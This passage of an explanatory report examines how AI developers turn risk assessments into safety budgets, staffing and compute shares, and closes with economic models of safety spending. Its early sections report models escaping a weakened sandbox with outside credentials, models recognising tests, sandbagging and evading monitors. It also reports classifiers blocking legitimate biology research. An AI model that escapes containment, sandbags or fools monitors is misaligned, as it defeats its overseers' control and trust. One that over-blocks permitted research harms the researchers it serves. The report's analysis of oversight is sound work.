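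Much of the argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, the absence of observed sabotage is much less reassuring, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail too. Its models did badly in tests of reasoning and acting in ways monitors would miss, which is some evidence for the claim. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now but questioned whether the company would notice trouble. He pointed out that the three cybersecurity incidents it had at first missed came from an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times.

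Anthropic's argument, if accepted, would have supported a rating of "very low". The company chose "low" because it had become less certain, which it attributed in September to the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. It had not found a model carrying out the kind of sabotage described in the threat model.

Anthropic changed its finding on known biological weapons for a different reason. It had found a gap in its filters for contractors, which The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure in the document. The models were less protected than Anthropic had thought, though their knowledge of biology was the same as before.

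For automated AI research the rating was also "low". The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than in February, and that its best task-based tests had saturated. A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show how much better a new model is.

### Why findings have become harder to make

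The easiest way for a developer to be confident that a model could not replace a researcher is to find that it fails simple research tasks. Once the model passes them all, the test is saturated and no longer supports that conclusion, because the model might be just above the level of the test or far beyond it. The developer then needs harder tests, which take time to build, or has to rely on the opinions of people who work with the model.

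On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. This determination had come to require more subjective judgement than the company liked. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic in effect did much of that work anyway in the sabotage report it published the same day.

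In the Risk Report it published later that month, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that they did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, even though Anthropic had shown them additional private material. Their criticism of the evidence does not mean that the risk was high, but it does mean that Anthropic's confidence rested on more than it had written down. METR issued an updated review because Anthropic planned to change the public text, and METR (2026) expected the revised version to reflect those changes.

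The present threshold for automated research is even harder to test. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic can also find that it has been crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles. Testing one model cannot establish this, so the company has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without much help from AI, and compare the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models. It must then decide whether automation plausibly caused much of the difference, or more staff and computing power did.

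Even a test designed to measure the relevant capability can give puzzling results. Mowshowitz reports that on the test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 had stood out, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, 4.5 points more than the later Mythos 5. If the test tracked general progress, the later model should not have scored lower. The models may have different strengths, or a few points may be within the noise. Either way, one score is weak evidence of how near a model is to the threshold.

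Models also increasingly recognize tests, which can distort the evidence. A model might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately perform worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In November OpenAI likewise reported more signs that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, recognized when it was being tested.

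Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, for more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this drop could come from the model recognizing the scenarios as tests. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often but escaped in only 3.3% of scenarios, which suggests that recognition isn't the whole explanation. However, Anthropic can count only the suspicions that a model voices or that researchers detect inside it.

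A behavioural test can provide much less evidence of safety if a dangerous model recognizes it. Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that did not recognize the test would pass 20% of the time. A pass would then lower the estimated chance of danger from 5% to about 1%. But if a dangerous model could recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 4.7%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate an objection Mowshowitz made to the August report, that test awareness undermines tests most when the model really is dangerous.

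Developers can reduce their dependence on any one test. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security listed monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing, and research into the model's internal workings. Transcripts are especially useful because they record real work, which a model is less likely to mistake for a test. But they take a lot of effort to review, and Anthropic discovered the internet access late, which shows that a company can store the evidence for months without reading it.

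### What a budget holder can learn from a finding

The headline rating is a poor guide to spending. In August, Anthropic's ratings became worse or less certain for reasons that required different spending, and an executive who saw only the word "low" could not have distinguished them. More doubt about misalignment was a reason to pay for better monitoring and faster review of logs. The company needed to repair the gap in the biological filters, then check regularly that each safeguard was running wherever it was assumed to be. It also needed new research tests because the existing ones were saturated.

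The coarse rating scale adds to the difficulty. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". Seven weeks later, "low" was the official rating. A one-word change like this could equally be a drafting error or a new assessment, so it can't support a budget without the reasoning behind it.

The hardest result to use is "not ruled out". It can justify spending as a precaution, because an unneeded safeguard wastes some months of work, while a developer that waits for certainty and finds its model is dangerous will be unprotected for the whole time it takes to build the safeguard. But the finding does not show which safeguard to fund. Suppose a developer cannot rule out that its model could replace a weapons specialist. It needs better classifiers and customer vetting if attackers would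 use the public product, but it should spend the money on security if they would steal the weights, since thieves could run the model without the classifiers or vetting.

Applying every safeguard as a precaution has drawbacks too, for users as well as the developer. Help Net Security reported that the classifiers in Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, including legitimate ones, and pass them to an older model. Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks had inconvenienced researchers without adding protection. Developers need to keep refining precautionary safeguards after launch to reduce the burden on legitimate research.

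A budget holder can learn more from the details of the tests. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the model's poor judgement seemed to keep it below the threshold, which is a reason to watch feasibility scores closely. If the next model's plans scored 6 out of 10 for feasibility, the case for stronger protection would be much better than if participants only finished their reports faster. The company could agree on such a signal beforehand and prepare a project to start when it appeared, even if it left the formal finding to its assessors' judgement.

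When several findings are uncertain at once, the most useful spending may be on measures that serve more than one of them. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet roughly the same security standard for new biological weapons and for automated research. That standard is the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute, and is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level regardless of what its rivals do. But work towards it would be useful whichever threshold a model crossed first, so a company could begin before its reviewers had settled either question.

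## How findings move computing power, staff and money

When a finding shows that more safety work is needed, the company is already using most of its computing power, staff and money for something else. It can redirect some of these resources sooner than others.

### How fast each resource can move

Computing power can move within hours or days. When OpenAI made its preliminary finding on Astra in August 2026, it moved the model into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, OpenAI's allocation of GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the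 total fell by about 2%.

The finding freed a lot of computing power, but other models used most of it almost at once. The percentages divide the total by model, not purpose, so they don't show how much went to safety work. OpenAI concluded that when new controls are introduced, computing power stays valuable and shifts to other uses. A safety team that wanted the freed processors would have had to claim them within days, perhaps before it knew what it needed.

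Staff usually take weeks to move, because they have to hand over their old work and learn the new. Some skills transfer better than others. An engineer who has spent years making models run efficiently can probably help build a system that monitors millions of conversations, but may have little idea how to tell whether a model is hiding something.

Hiring specialists and building secure facilities takes months or longer. A chief executive can approve the money in a day, but this does little to shorten the wait. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had begun a project to find out how its staff could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The first phase covered only an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic allowed six weeks for this phase but took six months, having put other security work first.

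A company also gains less from moving one resource without the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. In the model of software progress he uses, doubling computing power alone raises progress by about 37%. If safety research works similarly, a company that gives its safety team more processors but no more people should expect a modest gain.

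AI agents are starting to let developers use computing power for work that staff would otherwise do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day its people worked, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks that took 24 to 48 hours to do a task that had taken participants in the company's public reward scheme weeks to months. A company with such a system can add effort almost as quickly as it can reassign processors, but it still needs people to direct and correct the work. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

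Heavy use of agents also makes headcount a less reliable measure of spending. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. If a researcher moves to safety work without a similar computing allowance, the company moves only part of what it was spending on their old work.

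### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the total.

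In May of the following year, people told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise and had declined the team's requests for computing power. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but a source said the shortage had kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

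OpenAI's four-year promise had no yearly schedule, so the company could provide most of the computing power towards the end and still keep it. The lack of a schedule was also the pledge's main weakness, because executives could turn down each of the team's requests without clearly breaking the promise.

Altman restated the pledge that summer, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported. The new version covered safety efforts across the whole company, so OpenAI could count many more kinds of work towards the 20%.

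In August 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the added cost. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add about 2% to its total computing cost.

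Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that month, "We've shifted a lot of compute" (quoted by Mowshowitz). To compare that shift with the 2023 pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power moved, which work it came from, and how long the change lasted.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a more precise figure. It estimated that safety work had received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The allocation of computing power was one of three measures it proposed that outsiders could use to follow AI development. Anthropic chose this measure partly because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help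 monitor the speed of AI development*).

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, safety received 12% of the computing power used for research done by AI itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, give the same explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead says that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing power. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring".

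The 12% figure is probably a safety share. Three outlets report it that way, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares for different kinds of research. Her word "monitoring" seems too narrow, since the other reports refer to safety work in general.

On this reading, safety's share of computing was about twice as large in research done by AI as in Anthropic's research overall. If AI's research used a quarter of all research computing, it would account for half of the computing spent on safety research, and safety would make up only 4% of the computing used for the remaining research.

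The 6% covers a single week, and a large training run could have made that week unusual. The week also ended just before Anthropic began the review that uncovered its cybersecurity incidents, so the figure is little evidence of how the company responded to them.

The figure also leaves out computing outside research. If research took two-thirds of a company's computing power, 6% of research computing would be 4% of the total. But the company might also run safety classifiers on every customer's conversation, which could use much more computing power than its safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours of every workload, and its example log lists monitoring separately from research. With such a log, a company could publish the shares used for safety research and for monitoring.

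Business Today reports that Anthropic called its estimates conservative and acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people. A team that writes threat models or interviews biologists could double without visibly changing the 6% figure.

### Counting the people

In March 2026, a Bloomberg column carried by Mint reported an estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or at most about 3.4%. The companies had declined to give the columnist figures, so the estimate came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work.

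Glass.ai may have overcounted safety staff by including bug bounty participants and safety fellows on temporary contracts. It also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but it would have missed anyone whose safety work was not publicly documented.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic argued that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't reply. The objections are plausible, but none of the three companies offered a better number. Even if Glass.ai found only a third of the safety staff, the true share would still be about a tenth.

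A company's safety staff can also shrink without any decision to move them. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the about 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. This is one former employee's count, but it points to losses that a formal budget would not show, because a company can keep a team's funding unchanged while its experts leave.

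Anthropic moved staff towards safety work in 2026. In August it transferred about 150 product engineers to security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November it had also moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training (the initial training of a model on large amounts of data) and inference (running finished models). At that point Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

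These are large transfers. Moving more than 100 people would nearly double Glass.ai's March count for Anthropic, a count the company disputes. Many of those moving had been building more capable models, so the transfers probably took effort away from capability work as well as adding to safety work. How much they added to safety work depends on how long people stay and whether they get enough computing power.

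The reason for the November transfer is less clear. Amodei said Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, which also delayed that training. He called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had announced 20 days earlier that it had met its threshold for automated research. That finding may have influenced the transfer, but Anthropic's policy did not require a transfer.

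### Work that serves safety and capability

All these shares depend on what a company counts as safety work. Mathur reports that Anthropic was improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, to better align its models. A model that follows its developer's intentions more reliably is also a better product. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters to prevent the theft of its model weights and underlying technology. These should help keep dangerous models away from attackers, but they also protect Anthropic's trade secrets from competitors.

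According to KSL, Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. This partly explains why the company calls its estimate conservative. The choice of rule can affect the reported safety share more than a change in spending. A company might use 6% of its research computing only for safety, 20% for both purposes equally and 74% only for capability. For the same allocation, it would report a safety share of 6% under Anthropic's rule, 16% if it split the mixed work evenly, and 26% if it counted all the mixed work as safety.

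Anthropic's rule makes it harder to exaggerate, but it probably understates the effort that goes into making ordinary training safer. If executives treated the published share as a target, they might prefer a separate safety project to a change in the main training process that would do more good but wouldn't count toward the share.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tries to avoid the problem of classifying research as safety or capability work. It proposes setting a minimum amount of computing power for safety and requiring companies to publish all the code and results it produces, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to use this allocation for capability research if its rivals could read the results. The exceptions might need to be fairly broad, though, because publishing new jailbreaks and details of security systems could help attackers.

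Published research gives another rough measure. A LessWrong post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, found a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's output. The author acknowledged that the company's capability teams might simply have started publishing more. The count also weighted every output equally, whether it was a short blog post or a year-long experiment.

### How Anthropic connects findings to resources

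The Responsible Scaling Officer is the person at Anthropic formally responsible for making sure the company allocates resources in response to risk assessments. The officer must oversee how the company implements its scaling policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". The policy doesn't define "sufficient" or give the officer a budget or the power to transfer staff from other teams.

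The officer could put pressure on other teams by refusing to approve a model until a safeguard had enough staff, but this only works when a decision is pending. It is less useful for a year-long project that doesn't hold up any particular launch.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to help with longer projects by setting public goals, usually with target dates, for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says some safety work is hard to prioritize and find resources for because it needs several parts of the company to cooperate, sometimes against their own interests, and because it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A published date gives the people doing this work a stronger case when another team wants the same engineers.

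Anthropic (2026) redacts the public copy of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but shares the full text with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can therefore notice if the company neglects a goal that outsiders have never seen.

The goals are not binding. Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. GovAI described the roadmap as a detailed list of non-binding safety goals. Mowshowitz complained that the company called them public goals rather than commitments, and he already doubted that what it called commitments were really commitments. He guessed that Anthropic had kept the goals out of the main policy because it expected to update them often.

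### Which roadmap goals Anthropic met

Anthropic published its first set of goals in February 2026. By 19 October it had reported these results:

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had started two |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
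| Complete the first phase of the extreme-security project | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved by the later date, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the public reward scheme | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |
| Check systematically that training and models follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |

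The goals vary in difficulty. To meet the two April targets, Anthropic only had to start some projects and write a report. The report was meant to lead to further goals, but in May the company decided not to set any. It had begun a major project on data retention and thought its other internal processes would keep that work moving.

The jailbreak goal is much better evidence of progress because Anthropic chose the comparison in advance. The company compared its automated system with the best human submissions 24 times, using eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers for biological weapons. The system won 23 comparisons and tied one. However, Anthropic judged its own result, and the test covered only one kind of danger.

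The constitution goal was less successful. Anthropic kept the public document up to date and used research into its models' internal workings in its assessments. It also tried checking a sample of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That seems a reasonable way to save effort. However, Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less than it had intended, and it retired the goal without setting a new date for the remaining tests.

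The extreme-security project is the clearest example of how the roadmap can affect resources. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free people and resources for a broader security goal, "Leveling up across the board", which it thought would bring greater safety benefits. It was also sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

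The postponement was probably sensible if the broader work fixed more urgent weaknesses. But the resources moved from one security project to another, which didn't increase the total effort on safety. To show that a public goal can draw resources away from commercial work, Anthropic would need to report where the additional staff or computing power came from. Its published results focus on what it completed and don't include this.

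### Why findings do not release resources automatically

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish no rule that automatically releases resources after a finding, but GovAI describes one provision that could oblige Anthropic to spend more. Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and it can implement them at a similar cost. This promise depends on the competitor's safeguards rather than on Anthropic's findings about its own models.

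Anthropic comes closest to linking a finding with resources in its policy on automated research. Beside the threshold, it lists its plans, beginning with a promise to "resource and complete" significant moonshot projects on security. It also plans to collect and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment, and improve its internal search for jailbreaks. It doesn't specify how much money, how many staff or what share of computing power any of these plans would get.

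Anthropic started this work before it made the finding. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, it had already finished its two moonshot goals and its jailbreak goal, which had taken about six to eight months. If a rule had released resources only after the finding, Anthropic would have started those projects in November and might not have finished them until the following summer.

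## How much safety work should receive, and when

A company that wants to protect its safety budget could fix safety's share of resources in advance or reset it after each capability review. A fixed share is simple and hard to reduce gradually, but it doesn't change in response to the review results. By resetting the share, the company can take those results into account, though each reset also gives executives another chance to cut it.

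### The proposal for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that bigger models and more computing power would not by themselves solve problems such as spotting false but convincing answers or understanding how a model reaches its decisions. Only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, so they thought more research dedicated to these problems had a fair chance of making progress. They also thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

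These are good reasons to spend much more on safety, but they don't explain why the share should be a third. Bengio and his co-authors described the amount as comparable to spending on capabilities, and gave no calculation showing that a third would be enough or that a quarter would be too little. Their definition of safety work also covers much more than the safety research in a figure like Anthropic's 6%. It includes reducing bias, representing the values of different populations, and defending society against attacks that use AI.

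In the same paper, they asked governments for requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. For the budget, however, they wanted a fixed minimum.

Another approach is to estimate what safety is worth and derive a budget from that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. However, these budgets are for a whole society and do not show how one company should divide its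 processors.

### Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models that division. A developer splits its computing power among three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for serving customers. Any increase in s has to come from x or i.

The model covers a period of rapid progress. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at this pace:

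dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

- t is time in months, so dF/dt is the capability gained per month.
- K is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. The amount used for capability research is therefore xK.
- φ(F) is the research productivity of AI with capability F. Better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor, and Gan assumes a tenfold increase over the period.
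- ε is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the pace responds to computing power.

Gan sets ε at 1/2, which makes the pace proportional to the square root of the computing power used for research. If a developer halves x, the pace falls to √(1/2), or about 71%, of what it would have been at the same date and capability. A period that would have lasted 18 months then takes 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because K keeps growing, so the slower developer has more computing power when it reaches the later stages. If K stayed constant, the delay would be about 7.5 months.

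Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from all later AI:

dS/dt = σ(½ + ½√(s/s₀))

In this equation, s₀ is the starting safety share of 5%, and σ is the knowledge gained per month at that share. Gan sets σ at 0.086, so a month of work removes about 8.3% of all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

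The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or chance per month if it hasn't already happened, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the monthly danger of having AI of capability F in use, k(F) is the danger of each further gain in capability, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains after safety research. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down gives S more time to grow, but it also means more months of exposure to h(F).

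The baseline covers an 18-month period in which the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan then looks for the division that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

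### Whether customers or capability research should pay

If extra safety work takes computing power from customers, they get less service but new capabilities arrive on time. If the computing power comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release once it is finished. This delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. In Gan's main comparison, a unit of computing power moved from capability research to safety removes 25% more hazard than a unit moved from customers.

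The better source of computing power for extra safety work depends on how much of the released capacity customers could use at the end of the period. The break-even point in the baseline is a customer share of 63.5%. If customers could use everything that capability research released, they would have 95% of the total, and Gan finds that computing power for the extra safety work should come from their share. If the released processors suited only training, customers would stay at 45%, and computing power should come from capability research too.

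This answer is sensitive to the inputs. However much service customers could use, taking computing for safety work from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers if capability research's starting share is above 64% or if ε is below 0.31. The same is true if cuts to customers' services are allowed to exceed about 30%, because each further cut hurts customers more. But if the value of extra service to customers diminishes more slowly than Gan assumes, the computing should come from customers in both cases. Gan concludes that it should probably come from capability research at Anthropic, where at least 73% of spending on computing in early 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, although that figure includes free users.

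### Why the model favours early spending

The timing of safety work matters a great deal in Gan's scenario. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under three assumptions about the risk at full speed. All the extra safety work comes out of services to customers, who lose 11.5% of those services under both of the higher-spending rules.

| Safety's share of computing power | If the risk is 75% | If the risk is 25% | If the risk is 10% |
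|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| About 15% throughout | 58% | 16% | 6% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% | 5% |

A developer could get most of the benefit by changing the share it spends on safety only once. If it spends about 26% on safety until capability reaches 0.3 and 5% afterwards, the probability falls from 75% to 52%. If it could also slow capability research, the probability would be less than one percentage point lower than under the best schedule in the table.

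Early safety work does more good because more of the danger is still to come. It also takes less from customers, because there is less computing power to divert and the models they would have used are weaker. However, "early" here means at low capability, and capability grows slowly at first in the scenario. By Gan's equations, it reaches 0.3 only around month 12, so the developer would keep safety work at the higher level for two-thirds of the period. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

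These shares are easier to compare with the one-third proposal when expressed as fractions of research alone. The constant 15% is about 23% of the computing power used for capability and safety research together. The falling schedule starts above 40% of that total and ends at 9%. Judged by Gan's best schedule, a constant third of research would be too little at the start and too much at the end.

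A budget driven by reviews would tend to increase safety spending when tests found dangerous capabilities. In this scenario, that happens late, after the developer has missed the best time to build up knowledge.

Gan's model doesn't show that a real company should reduce every part of its safety budget as its AI systems become more dangerous. Gan treats safety research as an investment that keeps its value, but a company also has to run classifiers and monitoring on every conversation. Those costs rise with use, and Gan's model has no separate share of spending for them. The case for early spending applies best to research, recruitment and building safeguards, and a company would need another budget to keep the safeguards running.

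Two other assumptions favour early spending. In the model, learning depends on safety's share of computing power and not on the amount, so a 5% share produces no more knowledge at the end of the period, when the developer has eight times as much computing power, than at the start. If the amount mattered too, the case for early spending would be weaker. Gan also assumes that safety research stays equally productive as AI improves. The schedule would reverse only if that productivity rose more than about threefold over the period.

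*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that the case for early safety work also depends on early knowledge staying useful. In the basic scenario, a year-long pause for safety work does the most good at the start. If research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best starting point moves to month 9.2. AI that does much of the safety research could plausibly cause both changes.

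### What the probabilities assume

The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% depend on assumed starting risks. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. The starting risk affects the final risk, but not the best schedule or who should pay.

The assumed productivity of safety research matters more, and nobody has measured it. Gan interpreted another judgement by the AI Futures Project to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and chose a value to match. If the same pause cut the risk only to 50%, the best schedule in the table would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%.

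Under less favourable assumptions, raising safety's share has very little benefit. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the risk at full speed is 97.9%, and raising the share to 14.5% reduces it to 96.8%. Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If it continued at full strength afterwards, the same increase would reduce the risk from almost 100% to about 99%. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to spend a safety budget than for predicting how much the budget will reduce the risk.

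### When a fixed share is good enough

Gan also tests how much a regulator loses by choosing a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. The test covers 13 possibilities, including weak safety research, knowledge that loses value, and danger that continues after the period. For each, Gan compares a share chosen without knowing which possibility is true with the best constant share for that possibility.

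In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe probability. When safety research is less productive, catastrophe is much more likely, but the best affordable share for safety work hardly changes. A company in this position would gain little from revising its budget whenever its estimate of research productivity changed.

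The answer changes if safety work also advances capability, as better training methods often do. Gan represents this by counting each unit of safety computing as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 15% would then speed up capability research by about 2%. Customers would get better models sooner, which would partly make up for the services they lost, so the same limit on lost services would allow more safety work. A regulator who didn't know this would choose too small a share, with a loss of up to 5.9 percentage points. Reviewers could therefore improve the budget more by finding out how much safety work speeds up capability than by refining their estimate of how well it reduces risk.

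However, Gan's test compares one constant share with another, so it doesn't measure the benefit of changing the share as evidence arrives. Gan also takes the danger at each level of capability as known, but a capability review mostly produces evidence about that danger.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator can learn by letting a company scale it up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that the best worst-case outcome comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. This result holds even if the company knows more than the regulator and has more to gain from success than society does. A company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep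 the option of stopping, and society also benefits from that caution.

They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. Time consistency would be useful in a periodic cycle, but the result concerns the pace of development and doesn't give the share of resources that safety work should receive.

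Gan's companion paper compares fixed shares of resources with caps on risk. The AI Futures Project has suggested both, with minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and a cap on each company's monthly risk. Under fixed shares in Gan's scenario, less productive safety research raises the risk but doesn't change when each capability arrives. Under a cap, it lengthens the delay instead, and the delay can become very long. Gan sets both rules to cause a year's delay if safety research is as productive as expected. If it is only half as productive, the fixed shares still cause a year's delay, but the cap causes a delay of 25 months.

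Fixed shares can also increase risk if they slow development while safety research achieves nothing. The minimum shares Gan tests would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous AI for longer. But in all ten versions of how safety research might work, the minimum shares reduced the risk, by 15 to 71 points. The cap's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

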